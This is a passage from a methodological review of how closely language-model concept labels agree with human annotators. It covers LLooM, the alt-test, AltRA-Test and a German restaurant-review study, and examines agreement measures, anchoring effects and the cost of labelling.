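There is a good argument for the rule, since a classifier that labels an article "misleading" overstates what the text shows if careful readers can't agree. But the rule gives the same label to texts for which every rater finds the question impossible to answer and texts on which raters are confident but disagree. The answer guide tells GPT-4 to choose "uncertain" when the text is vague or ambiguous, but it doesn't tell it to predict that other people will disagree. Reporting the results separately for texts with and without a majority would show how much of the drop comes from split votes.

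### LLooM and two human raters

*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) did measure how well people agreed with one another. Its system, LLooM, performs the first half of a concept bottleneck's task, though it isn't a classifier. It proposes concepts from a collection of texts, writes a question for each concept, and has GPT-3.5 answer the question for every text on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Only "strongly agree" counts as a yes.

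Lam and colleagues tested 16 concepts, four from each of four collections: political posts on social media, toxic comments, abstracts of computing papers, and statements by AI researchers about the impact of their work. They chose both common and rare concepts and drew 100 texts for each. Two team members independently labelled the political posts, using the same five-point scale as the model, and one of them labelled everything else.

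On the political posts, Cohen's κ was 0.64 between the two people, 0.63 between LLooM and the first person, and 0.645 between LLooM and the second.

| Concept | Between the two people | LLooM and first person | LLooM and second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Event | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Political party positions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Social justice focus | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

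(The four values between the two people average 0.62, slightly below the published 0.64.)

On average, LLooM agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, but this varied by concept. For "advocacy" (whether a post argues for a cause), LLooM matched both people better than they matched each other. For "social justice focus" (whether a post emphasizes working towards a just future), it did worse. With only 100 posts per concept, each κ has a margin of error of very roughly ±0.2, so even the gap on social justice could be partly chance. Lam and colleagues looked at the disagreements and thought LLooM's labels were generally reasonable readings of the posts.

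Across all 16 concepts, accuracy was 91%, but precision was 70% and recall was 59%, meaning that LLooM missed about four in ten of the texts that the human rater marked. Accuracy was higher because most texts did not have the concept. Based on the published averages for the political posts, the human rater marked about 20 posts in 100 and LLooM marked about 11, so labeling every post as lacking the concept would have been about 80% accurate.

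The political posts also had the highest F1 of the four collections, 0.68 compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for the others. Only one person labelled the other three, so κ between people cannot be calculated for them, and the close match on political posts may not extend to the remaining twelve concepts.

### Rating a label that is already on the screen

The students and the LLooM raters gave their own labels, but it is quicker to show people the model's label and ask whether it fits. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked GPT-4o's labels this way. It presents a method that keeps classifiers from relying on misleading associations, such as one between food and a positive rating. The method isn't a concept bottleneck, but it also needs concept labels, so GPT-4o named each review's main concept in one word, such as "plot" or "acting".

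Kocak and colleagues picked ten of these labels at random from Yelp business reviews and ten from IMDB film reviews. Seven people rated how accurately each label reflected its text, from 1 ("not accurately at all") to 5 ("extremely accurately"). The average rating was 4.31 for Yelp and 3.81 for IMDB. All of the Yelp ratings and 70% of the IMDB ratings were above 3.

Ten labels is a very small sample, even with seven people rating each one. If seven of the ten are acceptable, the true share of acceptable labels in the whole dataset could be from about 35% to 93%. If all ten are acceptable, the true share could still be 70%.

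Another problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that several labels can fit the same text. For example, if a film review spends one paragraph on the plot and one on the acting, a rater shown either "plot" or "acting" will probably call the label accurate. If every review were like this and raters who hadn't seen a label chose between the two at random, they would match the model only half the time, even though raters shown the model's label might always call it accurate.

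Rating the displayed labels also can't reveal what the model left out. If a review complains about noise and the model doesn't mention it, the rater has no label to reject. In the previous section's terms, these ratings measure something like a lenient precision, but not recall.

The same limits apply to a concept bottleneck for hate speech and counter speech (replies that push back against hate). In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) use adjectives such as "hostile" or "conciliatory" as concepts. They ask a small Llama model whether each adjective describes a text, and use the probability that its answer begins with "yes" as the concept score. A second network then learns which adjectives matter for the classification.

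For their user study, Labadie-Tamayo et al. sent questionnaires to 21 colleagues who had not worked on the project, and 15 replied. Each respondent saw eight examples of counter speech, each with the hateful comment that had prompted it, the classifier's prediction and the five adjectives that had contributed most to it. They rated the relevance of each adjective, and of the 600 ratings, 42% were "relevant", 30% "maybe relevant" and 28% "irrelevant".

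| Type of counter speech | Relevant | Maybe relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 62.0% | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Denouncing | 51.3% | 36.7% | 12.0% |
| Humour | 30.0% | 27.3% | 42.7% |
| Question | 24.7% | 30.7% | 44.7% |

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are generally meaningful, based on a combined 72% for "relevant" and "maybe relevant". That figure is hard to judge because the questionnaire didn't include randomly chosen adjectives, which would have shown how often people call an unrelated word "maybe relevant". The raters also knew the classifier's prediction, so someone told that a reply is "denouncing" may find a word like "disapproving" relevant for that reason alone.

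Showing raters the surrounding conversation can also hide mistakes. In one example from another dataset, the model scored a short insult as "sexist" and "gender discriminatory". Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues noticed that these adjectives described the earlier comment, not the insult. A rater who sees both comments along with the word "sexist" could easily miss the mistake.

### Correcting the model's labels

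Some researchers ask people to correct the model's labels. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, then repeated the exercise without showing people the model's labels. They were training small models to recognize 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "joyful", "ironic" or "trustworthy", in Polish texts. To create the training labels, they had DeepSeek-V3, a large model, label each text three times and used the majority answer.

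Two annotators first reviewed 40 text fragments with DeepSeek's yes/no labels in front of them and changed any they disagreed with. Agreement was 70% to 80%, both between the two annotators and between each annotator and the model. The annotators then worked without seeing the model's labels. Langner and colleagues write that agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, but they don't give an agreement figure for this round. They showed the labels again for another 160 fragments.

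Anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible, is a well-known reason to expect a larger effect. Reviewers may confirm a label that they would not have chosen on their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of crowdworkers who label with a model's help, points to this bias.

The possible size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *P* be the agreement when people label without help, and let *a* be the share of disagreements in which they give up their own answer once they see the model's. Agreement with the labels on display is then

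*P*(shown) = *P* + *a*(1 − *P*)

If *P* is 60% and people give way in half of the disagreements, the study will report 80%. If they give way in a tenth of them, a reported 80% means that *P* was about 78%. Telling these cases apart requires the missing figure for the hidden-label round. The remark about a slight decrease suggests that *a* was small in this study, but the study had only two annotators, and they had seen how the model labelled 40 fragments before they worked without it.

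Correcting displayed labels also distorts the comparison between people. Langner and colleagues report positive specific agreement, which is the same as F1 for the answer "yes". It was 0.818 between the model and the first annotator, 0.803 between the model and the second, and 0.791 between the two annotators. It looks as if the model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. But both annotators appear to have started from the model's labels for most or all of these texts. Suppose each of them changes 20% of the labels, independently of the other. Each then matches the model 80% of the time, but they match each other only where both kept a label or both changed it:

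0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

A model can therefore score better simply because its labels were the starting point. The raters in LLooM's test chose their own answers, so the test does not have this problem in the same way.

Langner and colleagues also found that the first annotator agreed with the model more on common labels than on rare ones (a correlation of 0.63 between frequency and agreement). Part of this is due to chance agreement, which is higher for common labels. If two annotators each apply a label at random to 90% of texts, their positive specific agreement is 0.90, compared with 0.05 if they each apply it to 5%.

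### Newer models and checks without people

Some recent work evaluates concept labels against labels from other models. Bhan and colleagues, for example, score each candidate concept partly by how well a simple rule can detect it, measured by F1 against "ground truth" labels. When no human labels are available, a language model with nine billion parameters supplies the ground truth. A high score then means that the classifier has learned to match that model's labels, which may differ from a person's.

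*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this on a much larger scale, with a library of 33,732 concepts and a network that assigns them to passages of text. To validate the network, a language model rated 4.93 million of the network's labels on passages the network had not trained on. At the 3.5 cents per judgement that CEBaB's crowdworkers earned, one human rating for each of these labels would cost about $173,000. However, having people label a sample of 500 would cost less than $20, and if they did not see any model's answer, their labels could show whether the language model's ratings can stand in for human ones.

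Two other 2026 studies compared models with people directly. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts internally, had four people label 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two annotators, was 0.75 for both concepts. A language model given a written definition of the concept matched the majority label 92% of the time. This is a strong result for two fairly abstract concepts, but the comparison left out the most contested texts. It included only texts whose majority label would have stayed the same even if an annotator who had flagged the text as borderline had changed sides.

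In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), three models labeled sentences from BABE, a media-bias dataset, as factual, opinion or mixed. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 matched the most common human label for 71.1% of the sentences, Luna for 66.8%, and the open model Qwen3-32B for 62.7%. The models agreed with people fairly well on factual sentences but much less on opinion and mixed ones.

### Agreement by kind of concept

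| Study | Model | What it had to judge | How people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues, CEBaB | GPT-4 | What a review says about the food, menu and so on | Gave their own labels | Median match 89.3%, median *r* 0.814 |
| *What are They Thinking?* | Language model with a definition | Ambition, envy | Gave their own labels; contested texts removed | 92% match |
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Four concepts in political posts | Gave their own labels | κ from 0.46 to 0.78 |
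| *Beyond Hard Labels* | Luna, Sonnet 5, Qwen3-32B | Fact, opinion or mixed | Gave their own labels | 62.7% to 71.1% match |
| Ludan and colleagues, Fake News | GPT-4 | Often whether an article is accurate or credible | Gave their own labels | Median match 54.9%, median *r* 0.317 |
| Langner and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 emotions and other qualities | Mostly corrected the model's labels | F1 for "yes" 0.80 to 0.82 |
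| Kocak and colleagues | GPT-4o | Main concept of a review | Rated the model's labels | 4.31 (Yelp) and 3.81 (IMDB) out of 5 |
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues | Llama | Adjectives that describe counter speech | Rated the model's labels | 42% relevant, 30% maybe relevant |

Models matched people best on concepts that a text states openly, less well on concepts that need interpretation, and worst on questions that the text can't answer. The rows differ in model, measure and method, so the best evidence for this pattern comes from comparisons within a single study. GPT-4 did far better on reviews than on news with the same prompt and pool of students. LLooM did better on advocacy than on social justice, and the Llama model's adjectives fitted factual replies better than humorous ones. The results for ambition and envy show that agreement on abstract concepts need not be poor, at least when the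 concepts have written definitions and the most contested texts are excluded.

Agreement also depends on how ambiguous the individual text is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators in 14 studies, each time testing the models against one person's held-out labels. In the seven studies with higher agreement among people, the models' average agreement with the held-out person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that people disagreed on. Some of the difference between restaurant reviews and news articles may therefore come from how many of the texts are ambiguous, as well as from the kind of concept being labeled.

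## Does a model agree with people as well as people agree with one another?

A model that matches the majority label on 75% of texts could be a worse annotator than an ordinary person or a slightly better one, depending on how often a single person would match the majority.

Suppose three people answer a yes/no question about each text, and each of them independently gives the right answer 80% of the time. Their majority label is then right 89.6% of the time, and the expected match rates are:

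| Comparison | Match |
|---|---|
| One member of the panel with another | 68% |
| A fourth, equally good person with the majority label | 74% |
| A member of the panel with the majority label | 84% |
| A perfect annotator with the majority label | 90% |

The panel members score higher than the fourth person only because their own votes help decide the majority. A model has no vote, so it is fairer to compare it with the fourth person. A model that scores 75% is about as good as any of these people, and even a model that never made a mistake would score only 90%.

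Real tasks differ just as much. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. In one task, crowdworkers chose among 16 relations between two words, and two workers agreed only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on just 39% of these items, but still performed comparably to half of the workers. In another task, experts picked the better of two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched their majority on 68% of items, but the researchers could not show that it performed comparably to any of the experts, partly because each expert had judged only about 82 items.

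### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, for such comparisons. It needs at least three people who have labelled many of the same texts. The researcher leaves out one person, say Ann, and counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model on each text and how many agree with Ann. Suppose two of the others label the service "negative" and one labels it "unknown". If the model answers "negative" and Ann answered "unknown", the model matches two of them and Ann matches one, so the model is closer to the group on this text.

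Over all the texts that Ann labelled, this gives two shares:

*A*(model) = share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as Ann does

*A*(Ann) = share of texts on which Ann matches the others at least as well as the model does

Ties count for both sides, so they cancel out in the difference between the shares. The model wins against Ann if a significance test supports the claim that

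*A*(model) > *A*(Ann) − margin

The margin accounts for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when comparing the model with crowdworkers, 0.15 with trained annotators such as students, and 0.2 with experts. A margin of 0.1 allows Ann to be closer to the group on up to 10 more texts in every 100 than the model is.

Suppose the model is closer on 12 of 100 reviews, Ann is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Then *A*(model) is 92% and *A*(Ann) is 88%. The model's lead of four points has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. But the lead only has to be above −10 points, and it is 14 points above that, or about three standard errors, so the model wins against Ann.

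Now suppose the model is closer on 9 reviews and Ann on 11. The model is two points behind, well within the margin, but the *p*-value is 0.04. That would be enough for a single test at the usual 5% level, but not here, because the researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator and each repetition is another chance of a false win. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which with three annotators requires a *p*-value of at most 0.027, or lower if the model does badly against the other annotators. With 400 reviews and the same percentages, the model would win.

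The last step is to calculate the winning rate:

ω = (number of annotators the model wins against) / (number of annotators)

The model passes if ω is at least 0.5. It can pass without labeling better than half of the people, because the margin lets a slightly worse model win.

The choice of margin can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of their models, all four failed on every dataset except CEBaB's star ratings at margins below 0.05, and nearly all passed on nearly every dataset at margins above 0.3. The recommended margin is also largest for comparisons with experts, whose labels are usually the most reliable. The larger margin makes sense because experts are expensive, but a researcher who cares mainly about accuracy may want a smaller one.

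A model doesn't need high agreement with people to pass the test either. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a paper on the internal workings of language models, a model labelled 58 sampled items and won against all three human annotators. Its average κ with them was 0.44, and the annotators agreed even less with one another.

### CEBaB's four concepts

One of the ten datasets consists of CEBaB's labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. Calderon and colleagues chose the ten crowdworkers whose work overlapped most. Pairs of these workers agreed on 86% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. Five of the six models passed at a margin of 0.1 with no worked examples in the prompt.

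| Model | Match with majority label | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 87% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 0.5 |
| Mistral v3 | 78% | 0.1 |

For these concepts, several 2024 models were about as good as an additional crowdworker. The ChatGPT labels that Tan and colleagues checked in 2023 matched people's labels on 75.9% of texts on average, less than Mistral's did here. ChatGPT would therefore probably have failed the same test, although the two studies used different selections of reviews. CEBaB has been public since 2022, so some of the models may have seen its labels in training.

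Calderon and colleagues pooled the four concepts and did not report them separately. Pooling can hide differences between concepts, as their results on skin lesions show. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators on five image features pooled together. When they tested each feature separately on 100 images, it again won against all six on the number of colours, but against none on border irregularity. The smaller samples made winning harder, but they were the same size for both features. A model could likewise pass on CEBaB as a whole because it labels food and service well, yet still label noise poorly.

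### Rare values

Noise is also a concern because most reviews don't mention it, and the alt-test can be too easy when one label dominates. In a dataset of news summaries, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the article, and Mistral v3 gave it to 97%. Mistral's scores hardly correlated with the experts' (*r* = 0.10), but it won against all three of them. The other five models had correlations above 0.5 and won against none, mostly because they gave the top score much less often.

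The problem is worse for rare concepts. Suppose 2 of 100 reviews mention food poisoning and all the annotators notice both. A program that always answers "no" ties with Ann on 98 reviews and is further from the group than she is on the other two. It wins the comparison because it is only two points behind her, well within the ten-point margin. Given enough texts, such a program passes with the margin for crowdworkers on any concept that people mark in clearly fewer than 10% of texts.

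Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. At the frequencies in Tan and colleagues' CEBaB data, a review labeled "positive" for noise would count about nine times as much as one labeled "unknown", so a program that always answers "unknown" would do badly.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test also requires researchers to know who gave each label, and each annotator should have labelled at least 30 texts. Crowdsourced data often don't meet these conditions, because many workers label only a few texts each and some datasets don't identify them. The Statistical Turing Test, introduced in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), also requires researchers to know who gave each label. It replaces one annotator's labels with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group stays about the same.

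Omar and colleagues published AltRA-Test in November 2026 to remove this requirement. It replaces one label per text, no matter who gave it, instead of replacing a person. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, before and after the replacement. The example below uses ten reviews and the concept "service".

| Reviews | Three human labels | Model's label | Labels after the swap |
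|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | positive, positive, positive | positive | positive, positive, positive |
| 4–5 | negative, negative, negative | negative | negative, negative, negative |
| 6 | negative, negative, negative | unknown | negative, negative, unknown |
| 7–8 | unknown, unknown, unknown | unknown | unknown, unknown, unknown |
| 9 | unknown, unknown, positive | unknown | unknown, unknown, unknown |
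| 10 | unknown, unknown, negative | unknown | unknown, unknown, negative |

People disagree on reviews 9 and 10, which gives an α of 0.807 if the labels are treated as unordered. In review 9, the model's label happens to replace the one human label that differed, so the disagreement disappears. In review 6, the model misses a complaint, which creates a new disagreement. With the model's labels swapped in, α falls to 0.805.

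The permitted loss depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − α(people))

Here it is 0.1 × 0.193 = 0.019, so the model is well within it. If the model had also answered "unknown" on review 3, α would have dropped to 0.703, below the limit of 0.787.

The result of a single comparison depends heavily on which texts and labels it includes, so Omar and colleagues repeat it 300 times, each time with a new random sample of the texts and a new random choice of the label to replace. The model passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. Ten reviews would be far too few for this test, because one sample could include the same mistake three times.

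A loss in the mixed panel understates how far the model differs from people. Three labels form three pairs, and after the swap one of the pairs still consists of two people. If the model uses each label as often as people do, the formulas of Omar and colleagues reduce to

α(mixed) = ⅓ × α(people) + ⅔ × α(model and person)

A model that just passes therefore disagrees with people 15% more often than people disagree with one another. If two people differ on 20% of texts, for example, the model may differ from a person on up to 23%.

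Because α corrects for chance, a program gains little by always giving the most common label. In simulations, such a program passed only when human agreement was near zero, and even then in at most 32% of runs.

### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of texts, images, audio and video, though not every model could process every kind of data. With the default prompt, which lets the model reason briefly before it answers, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure somewhat overstates performance, because a model that gets up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Taking the majority answer from three prompts was the most successful single method, with 83 passes.

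In 49 of the 71 passes, α rose when the model's label replaced a person's. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The best open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, passed on 8 of 17. But the dataset mattered more than the model, as these four show for the eleven text models and the default prompt:

| Dataset | What people labelled | Human α | α must stay above | α with a model | Models that passed |
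|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Star rating | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 11 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0 |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.61 | 0 |

On CEBaB, even a model with three billion parameters passed. By the formula above, α was roughly 0.80 to 0.83 between a model and a person, higher than the 0.72 between two people.

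However, the CEBaB labels in this test are the overall star ratings, which are the classifier's final output, not the labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. A model can predict the overall rating well and still mislabel a review's comments on noise. The alt-test on 2024 models is more relevant evidence for the four concepts.

The three failures were on properties that could well be concepts in a text classifier. On hate speech, the two best models lowered α from 0.53 to 0.50. This average drop is within the margin, but it varied too much between repetitions for the models to pass. No model came close to passing on persuasiveness.

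The result on loneliness is the most striking. People agreed almost perfectly with one another (α = 0.89), but the best mixed panel reached only 0.61, which implies an α of about 0.47 between the model and a person. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the best panel to 0.69, still far below the human level.

There is some reason to doubt the human α of 0.90, though. The data come from *Loneliness Causes and Intensity*, a collection of Reddit posts that three numbered annotators each rated from 1 to 5. Omar and colleagues do not say who the annotators were. In one of the dataset's three batches, the three ratings are identical for many posts, but the combined score often differs from them. One post has three ratings of 2 and a combined score of 4.25, which cannot be their average. If the three columns in this batch are copies of a single rating, people agreed less than the α suggests,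 and the models were compared with a figure that was too high. Calculating α separately for each batch would help to settle this.

### How far to trust a pass

In most datasets nobody knows the correct labels, so it is hard to check whether the models that pass are as good as people. CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, is an exception because the original category labels are also available. People labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the other 36 did.

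AltRA-Test and the alt-test led to the same conclusion in 68 of 94 cases across the nine datasets to which Omar and colleagues could apply both. On a dataset of ironic messages, nine of eleven models passed AltRA-Test but none passed the alt-test. A researcher who ran both tests and reported only the more favourable result could often justify using a model.

Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. If people and the model both label "the food was average" as a complaint, the mistake counts in the model's favor, and a correct label would count against it. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who tended toward the same wrong label on each text. Models that were more accurate than people passed in every run when the models shared this tendency, and in 91% of runs when only the people had it.

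A pass also means little when people hardly agree with one another. The margin in AltRA-Test grows with human disagreement, and a random label barely lowers agreement in a panel whose labels are already close to random. In the simulations, a model that guessed at random never passed when human α was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when α was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when α was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human α is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets are below that limit. On one of them, where listeners rated the quality of artificial speech with an α of 0.05, all seven audio models passed with their best prompts. This limits what can be concluded from the totals of 71 and 95.

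Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit careless annotators to make a model look good. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with one another alongside the result. When that agreement is low, they ask researchers to use more texts and a margin of at most 0.1.

Even with careful annotators, both tests compare the model with one typical person, whereas reference labels usually combine several votes. In the example at the start of this section, each person was right 80% of the time, so a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. A model that is also right 80% of the time should pass both tests with enough texts. It would be a fair substitute for one of the five votes, but replacing the majority with its labels would more than triple the number of errors.

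### How many texts?

About 100 texts are often enough. In simulations by Omar and colleagues with four possible labels, models that were better than people passed in 88% of runs with 100 texts, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. With two labels, the pass rate was only 82% with 200 texts, so yes/no concepts need larger samples. On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 texts typically needed about 110 of them. For the alt-test, Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts, but most of their datasets needed 100 to 150 at the margin for crowdworkers.

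These numbers apply to each concept separately. At CEBaB's rate of 3.5 cents per judgement, three labels on each of 100 texts cost $10.50 per concept. Labels for a classifier with ten concepts would cost about $105, and those for the 476 concepts that Sun and colleagues used on DBpedia would cost about $5,000, compared with $9.3 million for labelling every text by hand.

With so many concepts, some unsuitable labels will pass by chance. If the model fell just short of qualifying on all 476 concepts, a test with a 5% error rate would still pass it on about 24 of them. Calderon and colleagues advise correcting for this when researchers test a model in several domains, and the same correction makes sense for concepts. A random sample of 100 reviews is also too small for rare concepts such as food poisoning, which only about two of the reviews would mention.

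## Does it matter whether the human labels come from crowdworkers, students or experts?

The same model labels can look accurate or inaccurate depending on who supplied the human labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, subject experts, crowdworkers and 13 models answered yes/no questions about the same political texts. Two experts labeled the texts on climate security and three labeled those on fiscal policy. On the texts where the models agreed most with one another, their labels matched the experts' about 90% of the time but the crowdworkers' only 68%. The experts agreed with one another on 93% of these texts, while the crowdworkers agreed with one another on 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher who had only the crowdworkers' labels would have counted about a third of the models' answers on these texts as wrong, although in most of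 those cases the crowdworkers were probably wrong instead.

Restaurant reviews are easier to read than political documents, and there the choice of annotators made much less difference.

### Four groups label German restaurant reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Annotators marked which of five aspects a sentence evaluates (food, service, ambience, price, or the restaurant in general) and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. The aspects are much like the concepts in CEBaB, and leaving one unmarked corresponds to CEBaB's "unknown". In a second, harder task, annotators also marked the exact words that name the aspect.

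For each task, 15 crowdworkers from the platform Prolific and 15 students worked in groups of three. Each group labelled 200 sentences by majority vote. The model, Google's open Gemma-3-27B, had 30 labelled examples in its prompt. It labelled every sentence five times, and the majority label was used. The expert, a doctoral student who had helped to create the original dataset, reviewed its existing labels instead of labelling the sentences from scratch, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10. The existing labels may therefore have influenced the expert's decisions.

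Two experts also labelled 924 other sentences, which served as the test set. They discussed their disagreements after each batch and refined the guidelines, an advantage the other groups did not have.

The table gives the agreement within each group as micro-F1, which pools the labels from all sentences before calculating F1.

| Group | Aspect and opinion | Aspect, opinion and exact words |
|---|---|---|
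| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma, five runs | 97.2 | 90.2 |
| Two experts, on the test sentences | 87.2 | 72.2 |

Agreement among the students was only 63.4, mostly because two of them thought that every aspect needed a label and so marked aspects as "neutral" when a sentence did not mention them. In three of the five batches, agreement among students was between 82 and 85, at least as high as among the crowdworkers. In the other two it was 51 and 52.

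One such student per batch is enough to explain the drop. An average sentence has about 1.3 labels, but a student who labels everything gives it five. Even if those five include all the labels that another student gave, the F1 between the two is only

2 × 1.3 / (5 + 1.3) = 41%

If the other two students in the batch agree with each other 85% of the time, the average over the three pairs is (85 + 41 + 41) / 3 = 56%. A few ordinary mistakes would lower that average to the published figures.

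The majority vote removed nearly all of the unnecessary "neutral" labels. The two students must have added roughly 1,500 of them, but the final student labels contain only 61 "neutral" labels, compared with 68 from the crowdworkers. The students' reference labels were therefore much better than their agreement suggests. If both had been in the same batch, however, they would have outvoted the third student.

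Donhauser and colleagues then added a warning to the crowdworkers' screen, telling them not to label aspects that a sentence does not mention, not even as "neutral". We therefore can't conclude from the gap between 79.0 and 63.4 that crowdworkers are more careful than students, because the crowdworkers had better instructions.

The students' mistake would make the explanation wrong even if the concept classifier gave "neutral" and "not mentioned" the same score, because a reader would take "price: neutral" to mean that the review discussed the price.

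### Agreement of a model with itself

Gemma's 97.2 measures how often the model repeats its own answer, so it is not comparable with the figures for people. It comes from five runs of the same network with the same prompt, which differ only in the random sampling of the output. If Gemma labels "the food was average" as a complaint, it will probably do so in all five runs, which will then agree perfectly on a wrong label.

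If two runs of a model give different answers to 3% of yes/no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 1.5%. But high repeatability doesn't prove that a model is right. The error rate could still be 30%, because both runs can be wrong on the questions where they agree.

A model's consistent answers don't necessarily mean that the texts are easy, either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also ran Gemma-3-27B ten times on each text. Gemma changed its answer at least once on 0.9% of the texts on which three people agreed, and on 2.0% of those on which they disagreed. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, changed its answer on 11% and 41% respectively, so its inconsistency was some indication of which texts were difficult.

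Gemma's labels were less stable when the researchers changed the prompt. They tried 64 versions, which left out parts such as the definition of the concept or the instruction to reason step by step. In the seven studies where people agreed more, two randomly chosen versions gave different labels to about 6% of the texts that people agreed on and 16% of those they disagreed on. Running a single prompt five times doesn't measure this variation between prompts.

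In the German study, Donhauser and colleagues also used Gemma as a classifier on the 924 test sentences, with 50 expert-labelled examples in its prompt, which gives a better measure of its correctness. Its micro-F1 against the experts' final labels was 86.3, eleven points below its agreement with itself and about one point below the agreement between the two experts. The gap between Gemma and an individual expert is probably somewhat larger than one point, because the experts' own judgements went into the final labels.

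### Classifiers trained on the four sets of labels

To find out how much the source of the labels matters in practice, Donhauser and colleagues trained several classifiers on each set and tested them all on the experts' 924 sentences. Gemma received 50 examples from each set in its prompt instead of training. These are the micro-F1 scores:

| Task and classifier | Crowdworkers' labels | Students' labels | Gemma's labels | Expert's labels |
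|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect and opinion: BERT | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Aspect and opinion: Hier-GCN | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Aspect and opinion: Gemma | 86.0 | 86.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| Aspect and opinion: Llama | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| With exact words: Paraphrase | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| With exact words: MvP | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| With exact words: Gemma | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
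| With exact words: Llama | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

For aspect and opinion, the best and worst sets of labels differ by at most about 1.5 points. The choice of classifier makes more difference than the choice of annotators. Gemma's labels had by far the highest agreement and the students' had the lowest, but Gemma's were no better for training.

When annotators also had to mark exact words, the gap grew to between 6 and 13 points. Crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long, or split one phrase into several. The vote kept a label only if most annotators had chosen the same words. If one person marks "the house wine", another "house wine" and a third "wine", the label is dropped, although all three agree that the review praises the wine. The crowdworkers' final set had 1,040 labels and the expert's had 1,426.

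Concept bottlenecks usually need only the aspect and the opinion, so for simple concepts in reviews the source of the labels seems to matter little once several people have voted. The expert's small lead may partly reflect shared conventions, because the training and test labels followed the same refined guidelines. Researchers can then choose by price. Three crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per sentence, while running Gemma on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a US cent. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful commercial model, would have cost about $0.36, close to the price of the crowdworkers.

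### One radiologist and 105 questions

The experts in the German study knew the labelling rules unusually well, but anybody can tell whether a review praises the food. Expertise matters more for medical concepts, because a lay annotator may not understand the text at all.

McInerney and colleagues used two kinds of reference labels for CHiLL, the system that asks yes/no questions about clinical notes. A radiologist who co-authored the paper and had written the questions labelled 50 chest x-ray reports on 105 features (5,250 judgements). For general hospital notes, the researchers had no such labels, so they used the hospital's billing codes for the ten most common diagnoses.

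McInerney and colleagues measured agreement with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was well above chance against the billing codes, but much higher against the radiologist's labels. They think errors in the codes may be part of the reason.

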